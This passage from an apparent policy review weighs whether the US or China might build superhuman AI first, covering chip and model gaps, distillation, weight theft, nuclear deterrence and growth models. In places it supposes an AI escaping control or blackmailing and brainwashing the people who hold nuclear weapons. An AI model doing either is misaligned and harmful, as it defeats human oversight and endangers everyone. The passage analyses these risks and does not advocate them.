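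Other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think sabotage would fail even if a government were determined to try it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and that a leading AI project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own weaknesses. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government could fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside. Bombing one country's data centres would also not stop better algorithms and chips from appearing elsewhere, and large data centres would matter less as AI came to need less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence might delay AI progress but could not stop it for good, and they are unsure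 whether it is worth the risk of escalation.

Some RAND researchers would rather not rely on threats. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand hostile uses of AI, whoever is ahead. A country that expects to survive being second has less reason to race or attack, but this helps only if no lead is decisive.

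### If the rival keeps going

Those who want the United States to have a lead have a strong reply, which is that holding back would not stop China. If China carried on alone, its AI could still escape and its laboratories could still cut corners. The United States would have avoided only the risks of its own project, and China would be the only country with superhuman AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Racing scores better in that case under the rough values they assign to each outcome, but they add that extinction may be so much worse than defeat that these scores are misleading. They mainly argue that such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less afraid and can still influence it through sanctions, inspections and perhaps the threat of sabotage.

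An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much the decision to race depends on the odds. In it, the United States is close to building superhuman AI and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of the system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead. It regards these outcomes as equally bad, because either would end its independence, so it goes ahead with the smaller risk.

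Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 8, holding back would be safer. It would also be safer if going ahead carried a separate 15 per cent risk of catastrophic war, bringing the total risk of disaster from going ahead to 23.5 per cent. But if China were certain to build the AI, a government that cared only about its own survival would race even with poor odds, because it would regard holding back as certain ruin.

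Someone who cares about humanity as a whole may calculate differently, because people could survive Chinese rule but might not survive an AI that nobody controls. Suppose Chinese domination is a third as bad as losing control, and China would run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control. The 20 per cent chance of a Chinese project is then only as bad as an 8 per cent chance of losing control, so holding back is better. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned this way when he considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

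Advocates of racing must assume that the rival will keep developing superhuman AI whatever they do, that they can finish before it attacks, and that hurrying will not greatly increase the risk of losing control of the AI. Their opponents must assume that the rival would slow down if they did, that they could detect cheating before it gave the rival a decisive lead, and that the risk of losing control is large enough to justify the risk of holding back.

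Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that found a better method of controlling AI could give it away, which would not require trusting its rival. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stray Soviet missile would have been bad for Americans too. Sharing a method of controlling AI would make a rival's project safer, but it would not prevent the rival from winning.

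Preventing that would take an agreement that inspectors could verify. Katzke and Futerman think verification is possible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They also argue that inspections need not be perfect when both sides have so much to lose from a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure that verification will remain possible, since better algorithms may let developers build very capable AI in ways that are harder to monitor. A government that wants such an agreement therefore has reason to seek it while the data centres are still too large to hide.

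## Could China or Russia get there first?

How dangerous it is to slow down, and how urgent it is to negotiate, depends on how close the nearest rival is. China is the only country besides the United States whose companies build models near the frontier. At the end of 2026, its best public models were a few months behind the best American ones, but its companies had access to far fewer chips. Judging only by the models, one breakthrough or one long American pause could put China in front, but a Chinese victory looks very unlikely if you consider only the chips. Russia is far behind in both models and chips.

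### How far behind are China's public models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which their owners keep on their own servers. For each major open-weight model, he found the first public closed model to score as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so Raschka put the gap at about three months.

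That figure depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 53 days behind when Moonshot launched it on 24 October, but nobody could download it until Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By then the gap was 64 days, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, found in October that the best open-weight model it tested, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a few days later. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's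 AI Security Institute, had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The three-month figure may therefore understate how far behind the Chinese models are. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States led by six to nine months.

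All the estimates except Wang's compare open models with closed ones, but China has closed models too. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If so, the best Chinese model may be closer to the frontier than the best open one.

### Models that nobody has released

Axios reported in November 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Raschka's method leaves these out because it counts from the day a model became public.

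Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July. A Chinese company finishes an equally capable model in October and releases it immediately. The releases are three months apart, but the Chinese company is nine months behind. If American companies hold their models back for longer, China will appear to catch up even if its laboratories are as far behind as before.

Who might get there first depends more on companies' internal models than on their public ones, because a company would use its best internal model to build the next one. A Chinese company could be hiding a model too, but a secret project well ahead of the public models would need a great many chips, and outsiders can estimate fairly well how many China has.

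### The gap in chips

Anthropic's claim that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. Nvidia is the leading American designer of AI chips and Huawei the leading Chinese one. McGuire estimated each company's total by multiplying the number of chips it would make by the power of each chip. For the figures that Anthropic uses, he assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips as he thought likely. On his central assumptions, Huawei's output falls to 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2027.

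Epoch AI has since arrived at nearly the same figure for 2026. In September, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with each Nvidia chip about seven times as powerful on paper as a Huawei chip. Huawei's newest chip has roughly half the power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

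Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Epoch AI thinks Chinese factories can supply enough of it for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. For the rest of its chips, Huawei has to use slower memory, smuggled parts or a stockpile of Samsung memory that should run out during the year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much of this memory as China made in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

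China's chip factories also cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they fit about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan does. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

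The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies, because Chinese AI companies use many chips that Huawei did not make. IFP, a Washington policy institute, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if no American chips reached China. Anthropic cites a study that projects a roughly elevenfold American advantage if Washington tightens its controls. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the present advantage at nine to one. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of seven to one.

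American policy could shrink the advantage much further. IFP calculated that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip alone would cut the American advantage in new computing power to between 6.7-to-1 and 1.2-to-1. So at least until 2030, the chip gap depends more on what Washington lets China buy or rent than on what Huawei can make.

### How Chinese companies get American chips

Some of the sales are legal. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. IFP (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's annual output is much higher, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so even on that estimate a million of them would add slightly more than a year of Huawei's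 production, more than doubling China's supply.

Chinese companies may not buy the chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell them. Brookings reports that after Washington allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it and Nvidia stopped making it. McGuire thinks Beijing was holding out for better chips. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which loses orders when they buy from Nvidia.

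Chinese companies can rent advanced chips more easily than they can buy them, because American law restricts the sale of chips to China but mostly not their use over the internet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the cloud as a largely unregulated channel. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips that are banned from export to China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, relays a South China Morning Post estimate that China has remote access to computing power equivalent to a million H100s in 2026 and will have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the estimate is right, Chinese companies already rent more computing power abroad than Huawei adds in a year.

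Rented chips are less useful for a project that its owner wants to keep secret or that another government wants to stop. The data centre's operator can see how much computing power a customer uses and can cut off access. A Chinese company could train commercial models on rented chips for years and still lose access just as it approached superhuman AI.

Smuggling gives the buyer the chips themselves. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Investigators have also looked into whether chips belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers, reached China. Megaspeed denies it, according to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026).

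In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies acted at the same time against chip smuggling, offshore chip rental and the distillation of American models. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects this to widen the American lead to nine months. Raschka's next few measurements of the lag will be a reasonable test of that forecast. If the lag stays near three months despite the new restrictions, Chinese companies depend less on American chips and models than Washington thinks.

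### Energy and talent

China has more than enough electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its huge programme of power-station building could help it narrow the gap in AI. Cheap power makes up for the fact that Chinese chips use more electricity for the same calculation, but not for having too few of them. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, illustrates this shortage. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the campus has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

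McGuire thinks China matches or surpasses the United States in research talent, data, algorithms and electricity. But Wang points out that many Chinese researchers move to American companies, partly for the pay and partly because they get far more chips to work with. A shortage of chips can therefore make it harder for China to keep its researchers.

### Does China need as many chips?

Anthropic has given conflicting accounts of how much chips matter. In May 2026, while arguing for tighter export controls, it wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

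China has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 29,000 H100s would finish the run in about 100 days. Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to about 30 times that many H100s, although its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

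But somebody has to discover the algorithms first, and that takes many experiments, most of which fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Parrack, like Anthropic, expects it to matter even more as AI systems do more of the research. China's shortage of compute therefore makes it slower to discover how to train a frontier model, unless its researchers are luckier or more inventive, or learn the method from someone else. Once China knows how, the shortage doesn't stop it from training one.

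Parrack also considers whether China could pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. If five American companies shared a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project that used every chip in the country. Beijing took a step toward pooling in 2022, when it launched a national network to share computing power between regions, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes. But training one large model is easiest with all the chips in one place, and a real pool would take chips away from the companies and hospitals that use them now. Washington could also order American companies to pool their chips.

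### Copying American models

Distillation may help Chinese companies partly make up for their shortage of chips. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that, in talks, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common in the industry, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

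Moonshot instead attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to its own architecture, including a new way of adjusting the model during training and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another. The Chinese columnist 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better than its predecessor even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation before it appeared. Chinese companies had released little of note in the two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro, and critics had taken that as proof that they could not improve without copying.

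Neither argument rules out that distillation helped. Moonshot could have designed the model's architecture itself and still trained it partly on other models' answers, which it could have collected before the defences went up. The new model does show that Chinese companies can keep improving when distillation gets harder. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

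A company cannot reach superhuman AI first by distillation alone, because it needs a stronger model to copy. Distillation can keep a company close enough to the leaders to overtake them with an idea of its own, but it becomes less useful if the leaders stop releasing their best models.

### What is China trying to build?

The Chinese government openly supports mostly the use of AI and the industry that underpins it. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for China to master the core technologies and build hardware and software that it completely controls. The "AI+" plan that the State Council published that August aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but it sets no date for AGI.

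The bank JPMorganChase thinks the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, while China is betting that widespread use, scale and AI in factories and robots will matter more. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI. He compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone.

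On this view, there are several races and China has chosen the ones it can win. But a country that could not get enough chips would have to concentrate on adoption even if it wanted AGI, so China's spending is weak evidence of what its leaders want. Many of the investments would also help with both adoption and AGI. CSIS notes that one senior official, Ding, runs both the party's science and technology commission and a group that steers research money towards semiconductor bottlenecks. Better chips would help China put AI in its factories, and would help even more if it later decided to build superhuman AI.

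Some company leaders have been much more direct than the government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was self-improving superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said his company is aiming for AGI, and in 2024 he said that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Both men had reasons to sound ambitious, Wu to investors and Liang to the researchers he hoped to hire. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, carried an article on an intelligence explosion, so the idea has at least reached party readers.

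The Chinese Communist Party could end up controlling the first superhuman AI without having decided to race for it. A private company could build the system for commercial reasons, and officials could then take control of it. The government's intentions matter more if success requires pooling the country's chips, because only the government could order that. Signs that it had decided to race would include one enormous data centre built with chips taken from several companies, an end to open-weight releases, and rules that stop leading researchers from travelling abroad.

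### Russia

Russia is not a serious contender, although Vladimir Putin predicted that the leader in AI would rule the world. The United States and its allies cut off sales of advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2021, Yandex, the country's largest internet company, had built its best-known supercomputer, Chervonenkis, with about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips. McGuire estimates that the first Colossus data centre in Memphis has the equivalent of 275,000 H200s, each considerably more powerful than an A100.

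Smugglers have brought more chips into Russia. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there within a few months. That type of server holds eight AI chips, so together they would have contained fewer than 9,000. Russia may well have obtained others since, but it would need many times that number to match one modern American data centre.

Russian companies can still build large models. In November 2025 the state-controlled bank Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Yandex instead began training its YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Starting from an existing model saves a lot of computing power, which helps a country with few chips.

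Russia can stay within months of the frontier cheaply by using open-weight models. It can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, adapt it for its army or police, and run it where no foreign company can switch it off. But everyone else can download the same model, so Russia could not reach superhuman AI first this way.

A partnership with China might give Russia access to better AI than it has now. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sber to work with China on AI. Russia could offer energy, good mathematicians and data from the war in Ukraine. But China has little reason to share control of a system that would make it stronger than both Russia and the United States. Russia would more likely buy access to such a system than own part of it.

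### Stealing a finished model

China or Russia could try to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. The thief would avoid the cost of training the model and of the failed experiments that came before it.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to attacking the hardware. They set out five levels of security, and only the highest is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. They thought AI companies would probably need help from security agencies to reach it. A company that let its researchers work freely with the weights would be far from that level.

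Stealing a model would help China far more than Russia, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on and China has more of them. Even China would run fewer copies than the company it stole from, so it would catch up only briefly before falling behind again, unless it was less cautious than the company, as Aschenbrenner fears, or the company had paused. A stolen model also loses its value quickly if its owner is about to replace it with a better one.

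Russia could do more with stolen model weights in cyberattacks or weapons design, where a few thousand chips might be enough, than in the race to build superhuman AI. Using them this way would make Russia more dangerous, but it would not make Russia the first to build superhuman AI.

### The likeliest routes

The most likely way for an authoritarian state to get there first is for a Chinese company to overtake the Americans while they are slowing down or have taken a wrong turn. The company would need continued access to foreign chips, good algorithms of its own, and an American delay longer than the true gap between the laboratories. Chinese companies already have the chips and algorithms to stay within months of the Americans. A safety pause, an accident or a court order could cause the delay. This route would become less likely if remote access to foreign chips were effectively banned,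 if the gap between publicly released models widened to a year, or if unreleased American models proved to be much further ahead. It would become considerably more likely if a Chinese model came first on private tests.

Theft comes close behind, and might rank first if AI companies' security is as weak as Nevo and colleagues feared. China would have to steal the right model at the right time and then get more out of it than an owner with several times as many chips. It could improve its chances by preparing a large pool of chips in advance, though satellites might detect this. Theft would rank much lower if independent tests showed that American companies could withstand a capable foreign intelligence service.

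A Chinese state project that relied on domestic chips is much less likely to come first this decade. For it to do so, Huawei would need far more high-bandwidth memory, or Chinese researchers would need an algorithm so efficient that a ninefold disadvantage hardly mattered. Kaplan's account makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. If frontier models keep improving with training runs of 10^26 operations, the outcome will depend more on who has the best idea, which we can't predict from estimates of chip production.

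Russia is less likely than the United States or China to get superhuman AI first, whichever route it takes. It would have to steal or borrow a nearly superhuman system, get the chips to improve it, and stay ahead of both countries while doing so. Evidence that Russia had a large, unexplained supply of chips, or that China was letting Russian researchers work on its most advanced unreleased models, would be a reason to reconsider this judgment.

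## Would an early lead last?

A country that built superhuman AI a few months before anyone else might dominate the world, or its rivals might catch up after a year. If leads tend to fade, the United States could recover from a Chinese breakthrough and would risk less by slowing down. But if they tend to grow, whichever country is ahead when AI takes over most work could stay ahead for good. A ruler might use even a short lead to make his power permanent, but most of the argument is about whether the lead would fade or grow.

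### From a better model to more power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence policy, lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over what the world reads and watches, or produce new weapons. It could also escape control or upset a country's politics, which might leave the country that built it weaker. CNAS stresses that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because it would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that designs a better submarine, for example, does little for a navy whose shipyards are full for the next ten years. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, which would make sense only if a follower can catch up by copying.

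Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, doubts that the AI race has a finishing line. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China are competing separately over models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. Leading in one does not bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most likely result is an uneven balance in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into factories. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

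Kahl's argument applies when AI is one of many sources of national power. Superhuman AI might be different, because it could design the robots, plan the factories and write the standards. In that case, a lead in models would become a lead in the other races, though perhaps slowly.

Bauschard has a good test for any claim that China might take the lead. The claim should name something that one country could then do to the other. The advantage should also work outside a benchmark, survive countermeasures, operate at scale and outlast the next model release. A slightly higher score on a general benchmark would not be enough. His example of a serious advantage is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

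The Lowy Institute quotes Dan Wang as "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage". He put the American lead at six to nine months and expects AI to matter a great deal, but he does not expect a moment when one side wins. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports his view. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it neither kept the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe nor stopped it from building its own. But the United States had few bombs at first, and unlike a bomb, AI might help invent the next weapon.

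### Could a lead defeat nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that a lead in AI would end in conquest. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The American economy is already far more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot make North Korea give up those weapons.

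Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, in which strength and skill decide the winner. Crises between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this, a country with superhuman AI would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons all at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would need to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right. Even with only 300 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all would succeed is 74 per cent. The attacker could improve its odds by sending several missiles at each target, but it could never rehearse the whole operation realistically to find out what those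 odds were.

The defender could also make the problem harder without advanced AI. It could deploy decoys, choose routes by tossing coins, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send orders in codes printed on paper. If AI could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, Russia could move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon notes that Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

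AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* takes the opposite view, that superhuman cyberattacks might disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. Fearon replies that disconnected systems are hard to hack, and that a cyberattack on a command system would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he sees little point in a debate where one side can give the AI any power it likes. His argument is therefore strong against any particular proposed weapon, but weaker against the general worry that superhuman AI would think of something he had not.

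Countermeasures also take time. A country that lost confidence in its submarines might need years to build an alternative, and the leader in AI, in the middle of an intelligence explosion, might act before then. Fearon himself accepts that a large lead in cyberattack could greatly help an army in the short run.

Nuclear deterrence also does not protect everyone. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power might not risk its own cities for a distant ally. Fearon thinks China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. China might therefore be able to dictate terms to much of Asia even if its lead did not let it conquer the United States.

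### The argument from speed

In arguing that the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom compares its lead over the next project with the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose the second project is six months behind. If that step takes ten years, both projects will have similar systems for almost all of it. If it takes one month, the leader will finish five months before its rival begins, and nobody else will have a comparable system during that time.

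In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adds two conditions. Rapid progress must continue long enough to put the leader far ahead, and the leader must be able to keep improving its AI without relying on outsiders. If progress is fast, sustained and concentrated enough, the first project will at some point decide what happens to the world. It might disarm every other military without bloodshed, automate almost the whole economy and stop anyone from building a rival system. It might also give power away, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill calls these possibilities speculative and also considers a future in which progress stalls and competitors soon catch up.

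Others could intervene before the project became that strong. A government could seize a private company by force, since the company has no army. Foreign governments could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless the leading country shared its model. An embargo on parts would work only while the leader needed more chips, because the leader could keep using the ones it already owned.

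This supports Bostrom's claim that speed matters, but does not establish how long the step will take. If it takes several years, the spies, imitators and countermeasures that sceptics cite will have time to erode the lead.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world through economic growth, without threatening anybody. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected that automated labour might raise growth to tens of per cent a year and leave other countries' economies far behind within a decade. Tom Davidson works out what this would require in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

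If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. AGI could change this because a country could invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, and the bigger economy would pull away. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

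He illustrates the idea with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds growth. If k is 0.05 and one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, the larger economy at first grows by 10 per cent a year and the smaller by 5 per cent. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After nine years they are 20 and 1.8, and the larger is eleven times the size. The formula makes the larger country's output infinite in year ten, so it can describe only part of the growth path.

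Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks leading in AI could raise the United States' share to about 70 per cent, much as Britain's share rose in the Industrial Revolution, and that China might pass half if it led instead. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

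No country makes everything it needs, either. An American government that cut off trade would have to do without chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until its own engineers could build them. Davidson thinks a country might accept this, because a temporary loss matters little if its economy will soon double every year. The country could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

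Imitation is the objection he takes most seriously. The leader must invent each new technology, but others can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Trade would spread the technology too. American AI would be most useful when combined with foreign workers, factories and raw materials, so it might direct German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

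Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of democracies that excluded authoritarian countries would be the most likely to try. But an authoritarian government might find it easier than Washington would to stop its companies from selling abroad. In that respect, a Chinese lead could last longer than an American one, although Chinese companies now give away many of their best models.

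A reply on the forum LessWrong, under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, disputes that imitation would stay easy. It argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human researcher will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it was months or years ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But software progress might level off while robots and factories still took many years to multiply. Countries that were behind would then get equally good AI before the industrial boom ended, and could still catch up.

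Davidson also considers resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would have an enormous economic advantage. But a race into space would favour a country already ahead rather than help another overtake it, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

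Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines the same disagreement with a more detailed model. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, imagines two countries or blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- the technology gap, x, in how good their AI is;
- the deployment gap, z, in how much of the economy's work AI does;
- the hardware gap, h, in how much AI their chips, data centres and power supplies can run;
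- the capital gap, c, in other productive equipment and buildings per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's amount divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person, y, is then:

y = αc + (1 − α)(x + z)

α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. In a simple example, the share is one third and the two countries have equal capital. The leader's technology is twice as good, and deployment gives it twice as much effective labour per person, counting people and AI together. Its income is then (2 × 2) to the power of two thirds, or about 2.5 times the follower's. If investors then gave the leader as much extra capital as its higher productivity justified, the ratio would rise to 4.

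The gaps also affect one another. During a head start, Sytsma gives the leader some extra growth in technology, deployment and hardware. After it has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

- Technology: dx/dt = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)
- Deployment: dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = λ₃h + μy

Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth. It is negative if imitation and catching up shrink the gap, and positive if the gap makes itself wider. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it. The minimum reflects that a country learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. ρ measures how far better AI leads to wider use. τ is a brake that applies when a country wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware.

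If capital adjusts fast, investment immediately follows productivity, and c = x + z. If it adjusts slowly, dc/dt = δ(y − c), where δ is the rate at which capital wears out. When hardware is short, h replaces z in the income equation and in the equation for fast-adjusting capital, because idle plans produce nothing.

There are four cases, depending on the speed of capital and the supply of hardware. The table shows when gaps grow even though each λ is negative.

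| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts fast** | Case 1: gaps grow if βρ > λ₁λ₂, so that use and improvement reinforce each other faster than rivals catch up | Case 2: gaps grow if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ), so that income buys hardware and hardware improves the AI faster than rivals catch up |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | Case 3: the same condition as Case 1, but the income gap opens later | Case 4: the same condition as Case 2, but the gaps grow more slowly |

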